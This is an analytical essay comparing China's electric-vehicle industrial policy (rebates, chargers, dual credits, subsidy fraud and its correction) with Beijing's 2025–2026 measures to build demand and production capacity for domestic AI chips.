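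The 2020 study did measure the effect of another plate policy. Between 2016 and 2018, cities began giving electric cars green plates, which made them easy to recognise. Li and colleagues estimate that this raised sales by 37% where it was in force, about as much as a 20,000 yuan rebate would have. They suggest that owners liked to be seen driving a clean car, or that buyers took the plate as an official endorsement. They acknowledge that the effect may seem too large to be true. The plates spread across the whole country within two years, while the market was changing quickly, so the estimate may include other effects.

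The results for chargers are more useful for policy. Drivers don't want an electric car they can't charge, and companies don't want to build chargers where there are few electric cars, so each group can wait indefinitely for the other. To separate cause from effect, the study used the number of electric vehicles already owned by taxi firms, agencies and other institutions. These fleets attracted charging stations that private drivers could also use. An extra 1,000 charging ports in a city raised private sales by about 20%.

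Building chargers cost about 26,000 yuan for each extra car sold, a little over a quarter of what rebates cost. This figure includes the full cost of construction, whoever paid, and assumes that a slow charging port costs 10,000 yuan and a fast one 100,000 yuan. It is an average for a period when chargers were scarce. Research in the United States and Norway found that the benefit of new chargers shrinks as the network grows, so chargers may not have the same advantage over rebates in China today.

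The study's numbers imply that chargers accounted for about half of private sales and rebates for 55%, while the study's own estimate for green plates is about 18%. These shares add up to more than 100% because each calculation removes one policy and leaves the others in place, and the policies reinforced each other. A rebate helps less if there is nowhere to charge, and a charger is of little use to someone who cannot afford the car. It is therefore risky to credit China's success to any one policy.

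### The dual-credit system

Rebates became more expensive as sales rose, and the dual-credit system shifted part of the cost to carmakers. Companies that make or import at least 30,000 petrol cars a year have to earn new energy vehicle credits equal to a set percentage of their petrol car output, or buy them from a company with a surplus. The system is called "dual-credit" because a second set of credits covers average fuel consumption.

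Sources differ on the opening rate because the rule changed before it took effect. The draft set a target of 8% for 2018. According to ICCT's *China's New Energy Vehicle Mandate Policy (Final Rule)* (2018), the final version dropped that target and began with 10% in 2019 and 12% in 2020. The percentages refer to credits, and a single car can earn several. For a fully electric car the original formula was

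credits = (0.012 × range in kilometres + 0.8) × efficiency factor

The part in brackets could not exceed 5. The efficiency factor was 0.5, 1 or 1.2, depending on how much electricity the car used for its weight. The BAIC EV200, a popular Chinese model of the time, had a range of 200 kilometres and an efficiency factor of 1, so it earned 0.012 × 200 + 0.8 = 3.2 credits. A maker of one million petrol cars needed 100,000 credits in 2019, and could get them by building 100,000 ÷ 3.2 = 31,250 cars like the EV200. If it built only 20,000, it earned 64,000 credits and had to buy the other 36,000. Cars with a longer range reduced the number it needed:

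| Type of car | Credits per car | Cars needed in 2019 | Cars needed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in hybrid | 2 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Electric, 200 km | 3.2 | 31,250 | 37,500 |
| Electric, 350 km or more | 5 | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| Electric, 350 km or more, very efficient | 6 | 16,667 | 20,000 |

A carmaker could therefore meet the 10% target with electric cars equal to 2% to 5% of its petrol output. If a carmaker still had a deficit after using every option, the industry ministry could refuse to approve its new models that missed their fuel consumption standards.

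The government later raised the required percentage to 14% in 2021, 16% in 2022 and 18% in 2023, as IEA's *Dual Credit System* records. TechNode's *China renews NEV quotas with eye on 2025 target* (2020) reported that the ministry feared a glut of credits because battery ranges had improved so quickly. The ministry therefore cut the credits each car could earn, to 3.4 for a long-range electric car and 1.6 for a plug-in hybrid, according to China Daily. The maker of one million petrol cars then needed about 41,000 long-range electric cars in 2021, twice as many as in 2019, although the required percentage had risen by less than half.

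The ICCT estimated that the rule would require new energy vehicles to reach about 3% of passenger car sales in 2019. They reached 4.7%, so the industry as a whole exceeded the requirement. The rule probably did more to push lagging carmakers and transfer money from them to electric car specialists than to raise total sales. By 2023, when nearly a third of all vehicles sold were new energy vehicles, the main source of demand was clearly something other than the rule.

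### The measures that favour Chinese chips

Beijing's most direct tool for creating buyers for Chinese chips is its control over imports. In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large shipments to the mainland, even though technology companies wanted them (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Later that month, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping such chips to China, even though the United States had licensed some of the exports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

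In November 2025 Reuters reported that regulators had also told new data centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Trivium China's *How China's AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency* notes that most data centres take some state money, so the order reaches far beyond government computing. The order was unpublished guidance, so officials can relax it without announcing a change of policy, which makes it uncertain how strictly they still apply it.

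Local governments also offered cheap power. In the same month, reports described discounts of up to half on the electricity bills of some large data centres. investingLive's *China offers big power subsidies to boost local AI chips* places the discounts in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and says they exclude facilities that use Nvidia's advanced chips. Technology companies had complained that Chinese chips used more electricity for the same work. If a Chinese system uses *r* times as much power as Nvidia's, a discount of *d* changes its relative electricity bill to

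r × (1 − d)

A 50% discount therefore cancels the extra electricity cost of a system that uses twice as much power. It does not cover the extra buildings, networking and engineers that the operator may need. It is unclear whether the discounts continue on the same terms in late 2026.

The proposed 80% domestic share for the national data centre network is the least certain of these measures. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) described it in June as part of a draft plan, and the government has not confirmed it since. The proposal would be looser than the 2025 guidance, which allowed no foreign chips in new state-funded projects. State telecoms companies would run most of the centres, making them some of the most important customers in the industry. According to The Decoder, nine Chinese AI chips, including designs from Huawei, Alibaba and Biren,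 have passed a government security review that clears them for sensitive uses.

Some cities also issue compute vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for renting computing power. These are the closest equivalent to the car rebate, since the company chooses how to spend them. But they support demand for computing in general, so they help Chinese chipmakers only if the data centres that accept them use Chinese chips.

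### Demand without enough chips

Mazzocco (2023), in *China's Electric Vehicle Industry's Internationalization*, warned a US congressional commission that the way China built a consumer market for electric vehicles would be harder to copy in AI and advanced computing. Hydrogen fuel cell vehicles had received similar incentives for just as long without a commercial breakthrough, so subsidizing buyers can fail even within the same industry and under the same ministries.

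Chinese technology companies want more AI chips in 2026 than the country's foundries can make, whereas in 2009 China could build more electric cars than people wanted to buy. An analyst cited in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) said that China's top foundry, SMIC, is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as the AI company DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the latest chips. During such a shortage, another discount or quota mostly changes who gets the chips and does little to increase production, though it can still encourage investment if chipmakers believe the demand will last.

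Market shares have moved in the direction Beijing wants. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports forecasts from the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Chinese chip suppliers would take 56%, and chips that internet companies design for themselves the other 23%. But an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues estimates that Nvidia alone had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. The two estimates may define the market differently. Neither figure measures what buyers would choose freely, because the US and Chinese governments both restrict access to foreign chips.

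A year after Beijing's guidance, Tencent still planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). It began to consider moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers only after Washington tightened its rules on overseas data centres in November 2026. Those data centres had supplied about 30% of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies, and renting from them let companies avoid depending on domestic chips.

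Companies that lose access to Nvidia chips are not replacing all of them. Three of Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expects Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. Car buyers facing a limit on petrol cars could choose from dozens of electric models already on sale, but Tencent may be unable to get enough Chinese chips even if it has the money.

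### Why an AI lab is a harder customer than a driver

A car is a finished product that a driver can judge fairly easily. If it is slightly worse than a foreign one but much cheaper, it may still be a good purchase. An AI lab uses chips to build its models. Slow or unreliable chips can delay the next model or make it worse, and the lab's customers can switch to a competitor. A discount on the chips doesn't make up for that if computing power limits the lab's progress.

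Software adds to the cost of changing suppliers. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through a platform called CUDA, and since Nvidia released it in 2007, other companies and researchers have built a huge collection of tools around it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is younger and has fewer users. A lab that switches must adapt the small programs that do most of the arithmetic, check that they give the right results, and retune the way thousands of chips exchange data. These are mostly one-off costs, so they weigh less on large buyers:

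switching cost per chip = cost of adapting the software ÷ number of chips

Suppose switching to Chinese chips costs 100 million yuan. That comes to 100,000 yuan per chip for a lab with 1,000 chips, and 2,000 yuan per chip for a company with 50,000. The example leaves out the cost of a delayed model, which may be larger, but it suggests why Tencent or Alibaba can adopt Chinese chips more easily than a start-up can.

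Experience with Huawei's Ascend chips shows that the software problem is serious but solvable. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run on Ascend, even with Huawei engineers in its offices. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept working with Huawei on running the finished model, which is usually easier. Earlier that year, Huawei researchers reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips, so training at that scale was possible, at least for the people who knew the hardware best.

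More recent evidence is harder to interpret. When the new American rules cut access to overseas data centres, the start-up Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that major releases could take more than a year instead of six months. These labs could not move their training to Chinese chips quickly, but the delays alone don't show whether the chips and software are not good enough or there are too few chips to buy.

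### Whether guaranteed orders make chips better

The case for guaranteed orders is that nobody wants to be the first major user of an immature chip. Early users find the faults, endure the delays and help write the missing software, and later users benefit from their work. If every lab waits for another to go first, the chip may never become good enough to buy. A purchase rule can create those early users, and the revenue pays for the next design.

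Chargers solved a similar problem for cars, and cost far less per extra sale than rebates did. By analogy, paying for shared software might do more for Chinese chips than paying for their electricity. The analogy is imperfect because many kinds of car can use the same charger, while software written for Huawei's chips does not automatically run on Cambricon's. The largest buyers are also backing different chips. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head, while Tencent may send more orders to Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, and ByteDance is designing its own chips. This creates competition, but it also divides the users who would otherwise improve the same software.

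The best precedent for guaranteed orders in the vehicle programme is its battery rule. From 2016 to 2019, a car qualified for the rebate only if its battery came from a certified domestic supplier. Carmakers, like AI labs, were buying an input that affected the quality of their own product. Li, Pham and colleagues credit the rule with helping CATL and BYD become competitive, and the two companies kept their advantage after it ended. But Chinese firms already accounted for about a third of the world's lithium-ion battery exports in 2010. The rule pushed carmakers towards suppliers that were close to the best in the world, which Chinese AI chipmakers are not yet.

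The argument against guaranteed orders is that they let weak products survive. Local subsidies in the first pilot programme protected each city's own models, but private buyers still stayed away. Li, Pham and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and Xing, which found that the later rebates attracted makers of poor cars, whose failures damaged the reputation of electric cars in general. A data centre operator that must buy Chinese chips is even less able to punish a bad supplier than those car buyers were.

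For vehicles, the government limited this problem by repeatedly raising the range and battery standards for the rebate. The chip measures reported so far include no similar performance standard. The guidance for state-funded data centres is based on where a chip comes from, and a percentage discount on electricity is worth more to operators whose chips are inefficient. The pressure to improve has to come mainly from buyers choosing between Chinese suppliers, and they cannot be very selective while they are waiting a year for delivery.

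## Local governments, rival firms and overcapacity

Chinese car buyers could be choosy because hundreds of companies wanted to sell to them. Most of those companies failed. Central planners had not picked most of the companies that succeeded, and had tried to keep some of them out of the industry.

### Outsiders with local backing

In the 1990s Beijing wanted a few large, state-owned carmakers, so it rationed production licences. Geely, a private motorcycle maker, partnered with a small Sichuan factory that already had a licence, and did not receive its own until 2001. BYD entered the industry by buying a small carmaker in 2003. In Pearls and Irritations' *China’s EV success was built on more than government intervention*, Fengming Lu and Xiao Ma argue that local governments made such entry possible because they controlled land, infrastructure and investment funds that Beijing could not easily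 withhold. Central ministries also competed over who should regulate the industry and which technologies to support, so an outsider turned away by one could lobby another.

State banks preferred to lend to large state-owned companies, so the newcomers raised money from stock markets and venture capital funds, many of which invested in dollars. Internet entrepreneurs founded NIO, XPeng and Li Auto this way. Tencent and Baidu backed another start-up, WM Motor, which later failed. The phone maker Xiaomi now builds cars too.

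The subsidy rules let nearly all electric vehicle makers compete, because any company that met the technical standards could claim the rebate. Of the 40 companies that received it between 2012 and 2015, 22 were private. *Do Industrial Policies Promote Equitable Economic Growth in China?* (Nie, 2025), a Harvard student policy paper, counts more than 400 entrants during the 2010s. The number of makers fell from about 500 in 2019 to about 100 in mid-2023. These counts vary widely depending on whether they include companies that registered but built hardly any cars. By 2024, BYD alone had over 30% of the domestic market for new energy vehicles.

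Barry Naughton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks this pattern explains where Chinese industrial policy works. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2025), Naughton said that its biggest successes came in industries that were fairly easy to enter, where many competing firms gave the state plenty of candidates. A simple calculation shows why the number of firms matters. If each entrant has a chance *p* of becoming world-class, and their fortunes are independent, then with *n* entrants

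chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each entrant has an independent 2% chance of success, at least one success is almost certain among 400 entrants, but the chance is less than 10% among five. Real firms copy each other and suffer the same slumps, so the advantage of having many entrants is smaller than this, but still large. Officials therefore do not need to be good at picking companies, provided they can tolerate hundreds of failures.

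### What Hefei got for its money

Hefei's investment in NIO is the best-known case of a city picking a company to back. In 2020, when NIO was close to bankruptcy, Hefei, the capital of the inland province of Anhui, paid 5 billion yuan for a 17% stake in its core business, valuing that business at about 29 billion yuan. The city also persuaded NIO to build its future factories there. NIO recovered, and the factories stayed in Hefei after the city sold most of its shares.

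The city could get its money back because other investors wanted NIO's shares, even if NIO didn't make money selling cars. According to Nie, BYD was still one of the few Chinese electric carmakers making a consistent profit in 2023. Lu and Ma argue that stock markets made this kind of investment attractive to local governments generally, because a city could sell its shares and move on to its next project instead of waiting for years of dividends. Hefei has also backed ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a memory chip maker.

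Other cities made similar bets and lost. Shiyan, a truck-making city in Hubei province, attracted the battery maker OptimumNano, and by 2017 it had seven electric vehicle assemblers with capacity to build 100,000 vehicles a year. OptimumNano then defaulted on almost 20 billion yuan, and production in the city stopped. Hefei is a poor guide to what a typical city earned, because its success is described far more often than Shiyan's failure.

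### Protection, then Tesla

From 2016 to 2019, the government protected young Chinese battery makers from foreign competition by limiting rebates to cars with approved domestic cells. The rule shut out LG Chem and Samsung SDI, South Korean companies that had recently opened battery plants in China. CATL and BYD still had to compete with each other and with dozens of smaller Chinese suppliers, so the rule didn't guarantee any one company's sales.

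In 2018 the government began to do the opposite for cars, dropping the requirement that foreign makers of electric cars have a Chinese partner. This allowed Tesla to own its Shanghai factory outright. Under the terms Nie describes, Shanghai leased Tesla 86 hectares for 973 million yuan, reportedly a tenth of the market price, and Chinese banks lent it 10 billion yuan for five years at about 3.9%. Tesla had to invest at least 14 billion yuan and pay at least 2.2 billion yuan a year in tax from 2023. The factory was producing cars less than a year after construction began.

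Tesla put pressure on Chinese makers of expensive electric cars, and Nie credits it with speeding up their work on design and driver assistance. It also trained their suppliers. By 2024 more than 95% of the parts in Shanghai-built Teslas came from within China, and suppliers that could meet Tesla's standards could also sell to its rivals. Tesla's effect is hard to separate from those of rising rebate standards and cheaper batteries in the same years. In chips, Beijing has so far copied only the protection of domestic firms. It is keeping Nvidia's chips out, but no foreign foundry is about to build a leading-edge plant in China and train local suppliers.

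### Too many carmakers

China's car industry sells more cars abroad than ever but makes very little profit. Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China’s Auto Industry* reports a profit margin of 3.3% for the first nine months of 2026, down from 4.3% in 2024 and 4.1% in 2025. September's margin was 1.4%, the lowest monthly margin on record. In July, the carmakers' association estimated that a 100,000-yuan car earned just 1,500 yuan in profit, according to Ren's *Rising raw material costs hit Chinese carmakers’ profit margins, price war plans* (2026). Even BYD's margin was only about 4.1% in 2025, according to the Economic Observer's *汽车大战：赢得未来还是失去未来* (2026). Li Auto's was 1%, and XPeng lost 1.1 billion yuan.

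Car plants also have idle capacity. *Why Is It Becoming Harder to Make a Profit in China's Automotive Industry?* (Zhou, 2026) cites official figures showing that they used 66.2% of their capacity in the third quarter of 2026, down 7.1 percentage points from a year earlier. The nine-month average was 69.0%, compared with 73.5% for all manufacturing. The car industry figures include plants that make petrol cars, whose sales are falling sharply, so they probably overstate how much electric car capacity is idle.

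Spare capacity makes price wars hard to stop. Suppose a factory can build 100,000 cars a year, costs 2 billion yuan a year whether it runs or not, and spends another 80,000 yuan on parts and labour for each car. At full output, each car costs 100,000 yuan. If the factory sells only 66,000 cars, each one costs about 110,000. A price of 95,000 yuan doesn't cover that, but each sale still brings in 15,000 yuan more than the parts and labour cost. The owner loses about 1 billion yuan a year by selling at that price and 2 billion by stopping production. Every carmaker with spare capacity faces the same choice, so they all keep cutting prices.

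In a normal market, some of these companies would run out of money and close. The Economic Observer blames much of the delay on local governments, which relax capacity limits to attract factories and then protect those factories when they fail. The strongest companies keep expanding while the weakest hold on to half-empty plants.

Exports have absorbed some of the surplus, but foreign governments have responded by raising tariffs. In 2024 the European Union added duties of up to 35.3% to its existing 10% tariff on electric cars from China, and the United States raised its tariff to 100%.

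Beijing calls this kind of ruinous competition "involution" and has campaigned against it since 2025. That June, 17 large carmakers promised to pay their suppliers within 60 days, after years of using late payment to finance price cuts. A revised competition law followed in October 2025, barring large companies from imposing unreasonable payment terms on small ones. The campaign has not restored profits. Cui Dongshu of the passenger car association still considers price wars the root cause of the low margins in 2026, but costs have also risen faster than revenue. Yicai reports that revenue per vehicle across the industry rose 5.8% in the first nine months, while costs per vehicle rose 7%. Sales of more expensive models and exports could be hiding price cuts in those averages, but higher metal and chip prices clearly contributed to the low margins.

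This way of building an industry has been very hard on investors and suppliers. The result looks better for the state, because CKGSB Knowledge's *Price wars and survival* puts Chinese makers' share of the world market for new energy vehicles at 61%.

### Many chip designers and one main foundry

AI chip design looks a lot like the early electric car industry. A designer can start without a factory, as NIO did when it paid JAC to build its cars, and many have. Huawei's rivals include Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Enflame, and the chip units of Alibaba (T-Head) and Baidu (Kunlunxin). Moore Threads and MetaX went public in late 2025 and Biren in early 2026. Some AI labs are now designing chips too, as Li (2026) reports in *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips*.

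But nearly all of these companies need the same production lines. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, lists Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, T-Head and Kunlunxin among the users of SMIC's N+2 process, its version of 7 nm. SMIC has newer processes, but too few of the chips made with them work. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider the shortage of production capacity a more immediate problem for China than chip design.

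SMIC does not publish how it divides its advanced capacity. The 钛媒体 column *华为43%，寒武11%* puts Huawei's share in 2026 at 43% and Cambricon's at 11%. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay that draws on industry contacts, says that SMIC gave in to pressure from the central authorities and committed most of this capacity to Huawei. The two accounts differ on whether Huawei gets more than half, but in both it gets by far the largest share. investingLive's *Huawei gains state backing as chip shortages worsen under U.S. curbs* (2025) relays a report that the government ordered SMIC to put Huawei first, and that AI start-ups were delaying projects for lack of chips.

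Huawei also needs these lines for its phone processors. Cambricon reportedly aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware points out that this would require SMIC to take capacity from other important customers. Cambricon may therefore be unable to sell more of a chip that customers want, whereas a carmaker with a popular model could build or rent another factory.

The queue for foundry capacity in China may soon get longer. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its rules for overseas foundries that make chips for Chinese designers. According to the Economic Observer's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), the change covers phone, car and networking chips at 16 nm and below, many of which previously needed no licence. Some of the affected designers will now look for capacity in China.

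### Huawei as lead firm

Chinese industrial policy has a standard way of organising a supply chain around one company. Schindowski and colleagues describe a "chain leader" system in which a senior official or a central state-owned enterprise clears obstacles and gathers resources, while the lead firm, or "chain owner", connects suppliers and often buys shares in them. For chips, the official appears to be Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, and the lead firm appears to be Huawei.

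The change began after 2022. In July 2022, investigators opened cases against the industry minister, Xiao Yaqing, and the head of the Big Fund, Ding Wenwu (Taipei Times, 2022). The American Affairs essay describes what followed as a Huawei-centred model backed by Ding Xuexiang and the planning agency NDRC, with the Big Fund in a supporting role. It says Huawei is at the centre of about 2,000 companies, and that the industry ministry, which supervises the Big Fund, thinks Huawei has been given too much influence.

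The evidence for this account is uneven. State media have named Ding as the person in charge of chip strategy, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Daily Sabah. Trivium China noted that state television showed Ding touring Huawei's secretive chip research lab in May 2026. An earlier American Affairs article describes another vice premier, Ma Kai, leading the government's chip group in the 2010s, so having a vice premier in charge of chips is not new. Huawei's role has changed since then, and apparently the NDRC's has too.

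Huawei's coordinating role is well supported, though mostly by anonymous sources, including three who described it to Reuters. The American Affairs essay agrees about the role but criticises the Reuters report for getting details of Huawei's facilities wrong. Hmaidi (2024), in *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain*, traces investments by Huawei's venture arm and the Shenzhen government in companies throughout the supply chain. Hmaidi also cites reports that Huawei received 215 billion yuan from the central and Shenzhen governments from 2021 onwards, either for its own plants or to support other firms. If those reports are right, Huawei received more than the entire second round of the Big Fund.

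No public document gives Huawei a formal mandate. Naughton infers one, calling it "inconceivable" that Huawei could do all this without the government's permission and support. Naughton also reads Huawei's prominence as a sign that the state lacks the skills to organise the industry itself and has to rely on a company that has them. It is reasonable to be confident that Huawei coordinates much of the supply chain with high-level approval, but it is much less certain who gives the orders and how much money comes with them.

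### Whether competition can still pick winners

With so many designers, China is likely to produce some good AI chips. But they all depend on a foundry, so the earlier calculation needs another term. If *q* is the chance that Chinese foundries can make advanced chips well and in volume, then

chance of a competitive chip in volume = q × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

Suppose each of 15 chip designers has a 20% chance of producing an excellent design. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 96%. But if they all depend on one factory or supplier that has a 50% chance of delivering, the overall chance is only 48%, and even a thousand designers could not raise it above 50%. Chinese car companies faced no comparable limit, because they did not all depend on a single factory or supplier.

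Scarcity also changes who does the choosing. Drivers compared finished cars, and money followed their decisions. SMIC has to allocate wafers before most customers can try the chips, and officials influence the allocation. The best use of a scarce wafer is the design that gets the most useful computing out of it:

computing per wafer = working chips per wafer × performance per chip

If a wafer yields 25 working chips with a performance of 1.0 each from one company's design, and 15 with a performance of 1.3 each from another's, the first design provides 25 units of computing and the second 19.5. Giving the wafer to the second company for political reasons would waste more than a fifth of the computing it could provide. SMIC knows how many chips work and customers know how well they run, so a foundry free to sell to the highest bidder might come close to the allocation that produces the most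 computing. A foundry instructed to put Huawei first has to allocate wafers without regard to that information.

The case for centralising the work around Huawei is that it may be the only company able to fix the shortage. Toolmakers, materials suppliers and foundries have to solve problems together, and fifteen small designers competing for wafers will not organise that. Naughton, who is generally sceptical of state-led projects, accepts that China's space programme succeeded under central direction. The danger is that Huawei helps to run a supply chain on which its competitors in AI chips depend. Other companies already resent it for hiring away their engineers, according to the American Affairs essay. DiPippo and colleagues warn more generally that centralisation may suppress the local experiments behind China's earlier gains.

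Chip manufacturing still has some competition, though. Huawei is building its own plants in Shenzhen and Dongguan, and its affiliate SiCarrier is challenging the established toolmakers AMEC and Naura. Cities also still back rival companies. Ho (2025), in *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, credits local support for the success of Hefei's CXMT and of YMTC, a flash memory maker in Wuhan that Ho places at the world's technological frontier. Their success in a business that is very hard to enter counts against Naughton's view that China cannot create such champions. But both companies make memory chips, and no city has yet produced another logic chipmaker comparable to SMIC.

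A second source of 7 nm chips would do more for competition than ten more chip designers. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is reportedly starting production, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Biren is among the companies said to be exploring Hua Hong's process, according to domain-b's *China’s No. 2 chipmaker prepares 7nm process as Beijing pushes semiconductor self-reliance*. If Huawei's own plants work, it could also move its orders there and free a large part of SMIC's capacity for rivals.

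The chip shortage might also ease sooner than buyers expect. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend chips by the end of 2025. But other chip designers need manufacturing capacity too, and in 2026 buyers were still waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. Until the shortage eases, firms cannot count on getting their chips made, even if competition shows that their designs are good.

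### Older chips could still go the way of cars

Far more Chinese companies can make chips at 28 nm and above, which are easier to produce. Ho describes cities subsidising rival producers with little regard for what the rest of the country is building, which pushes down prices at home and abroad. The same process filled China with car factories. The French think tank Institut Montaigne reports that many Chinese analysts regard the duplication as an intentional, temporary stage that the state tolerates until the weaker firms disappear. Ho disagrees that Beijing intends it, and notes that central officials have repeatedly warned chipmakers about overcapacity. The history of the car industry supports Ho's account, since Beijing has been trying for years to reduce the number of carmakers despite local resistance.

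For now there is no glut. TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity and Hua Hong at 102.8% in the second quarter of 2026. A foundry can exceed 100% because rated capacity is not a strict limit. SMIC has also been raising its prices, according to James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) partly credits the AI boom, because every AI server also needs power management and interface chips, which foundries make on older processes.

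High prices and full factories also persuade companies and cities to build more. New plants take years to finish, and many could open together just as the boom fades. Their owners would then have the same reason as carmakers to keep selling below full cost. The surplus would do little for AI companies, because a line equipped for power management chips cannot simply switch to 7 nm processors. China could therefore have too many older chips while still being short of advanced ones, and a fall in the price of older chips would not be evidence about the supply of advanced ones.

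## Fraud, failed projects and how policy was corrected

By 2015 some electric vehicle companies were collecting rebates for vehicles that did not exist. The chip programme has had its own scandals, including an $18.5 billion factory that never made a chip and corruption at the top of the Big Fund. The history of electric vehicles gives reason to doubt that such scandals mean the chip programme will fail.

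### How companies faked sales

The rebate went to manufacturers, so officials had to check the sales that manufacturers reported, usually by counting vehicle licences. ICCT's *Adjustment to subsidies for new energy vehicles in China* (2017) explains that some manufacturers bribed local registration offices to issue licences for vehicles they had never built. This was harder with private cars, which buyers registered themselves, than with buses and company fleets.

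The finance ministry found that Suzhou Gemsea, a bus maker, had invented almost its entire electric vehicle business, forging manufacturing certificates, sales papers and licences, according to Fortune's *China Punishes 5 Auto Firms for Green Car Subsidy Violations* (2016). Four other companies claimed rebates for vehicles they had not finished building. Lifan and Hengtong Bus built vehicles with substandard batteries, in cases involving 320 million yuan of subsidies (Fortune (2016)).

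Other companies faked sales of real vehicles. Radio Free Asia's *China Fights Fraud in The Auto Sector* describes carmakers that put batteries into existing models, "sold" them to phantom companies and claimed up to 100,000 yuan for each car, though nobody ever drove them. An inspector who checked only the papers, the registration and the battery might have found nothing wrong.

The size of the rebates helps explain why most of the companies caught in 2016 made buses. That year the central government paid at most 55,000 yuan for a battery-powered car, but up to 250,000 yuan for a bus between 6 and 8 metres long. Cities could add as much as they liked. If a city matched the central rebate, the manufacturer received up to 500,000 yuan for a small bus, which could make the bus profitable even if nobody wanted it.

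### The 2016 inquiry and the later audit

In 2016 the finance ministry examined 90 manufacturers and 401,000 vehicles. That September it named five companies as "classic cases" (IndustryWeek, *Phantom Sales, Faked Papers Found in China Auto Subsidy Probe*, 2016). They had obtained 1.01 billion yuan in 2015 for 3,547 unfinished or unsold vehicles, according to Li's *Five NEV swindlers exposed, punished* (2016). Gemsea obtained 261.6 million yuan of this and a King Long subsidiary about 520 million. Gemsea lost its production licence and had to repay its subsidies. The other four had to repay the money plus a fine of half that amount.

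The fines alone were a weak deterrent. If a company falsely claims a sum *S* and has a chance *p* of being caught, then

expected gain = (1 − p) × S − p × 0.5 × S = S × (1 − 1.5p)

Fraud therefore pays on average unless the chance of being caught is above two-thirds. The formula leaves out the loss of future subsidies, which mattered more to companies that planned to stay in business than to one like Gemsea, which had little real business to protect.

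In *Beijing Recovers 2.3 Billion Yuan Amid Crackdown on Green-Car Subsidy Fraud*, Che puts total fraud, including the five cases, at an estimated 10 billion yuan. Che also gives a lower figure for the five companies, 489.4 million yuan, which appears to leave out King Long's subsidiary.

In 2025 the industry ministry published an audit of subsidy claims for vehicles sold from 2016 to 2020. It disqualified 21,725 vehicles and 864.9 million yuan of subsidies, and Chery and BYD accounted for more than half of the vehicles, according to The Standard's *China's Chery, BYD may have to repay subsidies after audit finds irregularities*. SMM's *MIIT reduces new energy subsidies for automakers* (2025) describes the sum as the difference between what carmakers applied for and what the ministry approved. How much the state had already paid is unclear, so the whole sum should not be counted as stolen.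 Some vehicles had not been driven far enough, and manufacturers could not supply operating data for others. CarSifu's *Chery denies improper subsidy claims on eco-friendly cars* (2025) reports that Chery denied making improper claims and attributed the problem to missing receipts for cars sold more than five years earlier.

The official totals for central rebates are 33.4 billion yuan for 2009–2015 and 32.9 billion for 2016–2020, the latter from Caixin's *China’s Total NEV Subsidies Jumped Tenfold* (2021):

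| Sum | Billion yuan | Share of official rebates in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained by the five companies punished in 2016 | 1.01 | 3% |
| Recovered by March 2017 | 2.3 | 7% |
| Estimated fraud up to 2015 | about 10 | 30% |
| Claims rejected in the 2025 audit | 0.86 | 2.6% |

These shares may be too high, because the official totals look incomplete. They add up to roughly $10 billion, while Kennedy, in *China's EV Sector*, estimates $48.9 billion of rebates for the same years. Late payments and local rebates explain some, but probably not all, of the difference.

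The 2025 audit's findings also look much worse as a share of the claims it reviewed. It approved nearly 1.7 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *A Single Carmaker Took a Third of China’s USD203 Million*, so it rejected about a third of the money claimed. The audit probably settled a last batch of claims, which would include many of the doubtful ones. Yicai treats the 1.7 billion as the cost of the whole five-year programme, but that cannot be right, because BYD's share was only 15.7 million yuan, enough for a few hundred cars.

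### Which rule closed which loophole

The government rewrote the rebate rules in December 2016 and tightened them again in 2018 and 2019. Each main change dealt with a different way of cheating or a different reason to cheat:

| Problem | Correction | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Papers for a vehicle that did not exist | Payment only after officials had checked invoices and registrations; on-board monitoring in every new vehicle | Claims approved by corrupt officials |
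| A real vehicle that nobody used | Minimum mileage for vehicles not owned by private individuals | Vehicles driven only to reach the mileage |
| Poor batteries and inefficient vehicles | Minimum battery density and limits on energy use; production tests | Production vehicles worse than the tested one |
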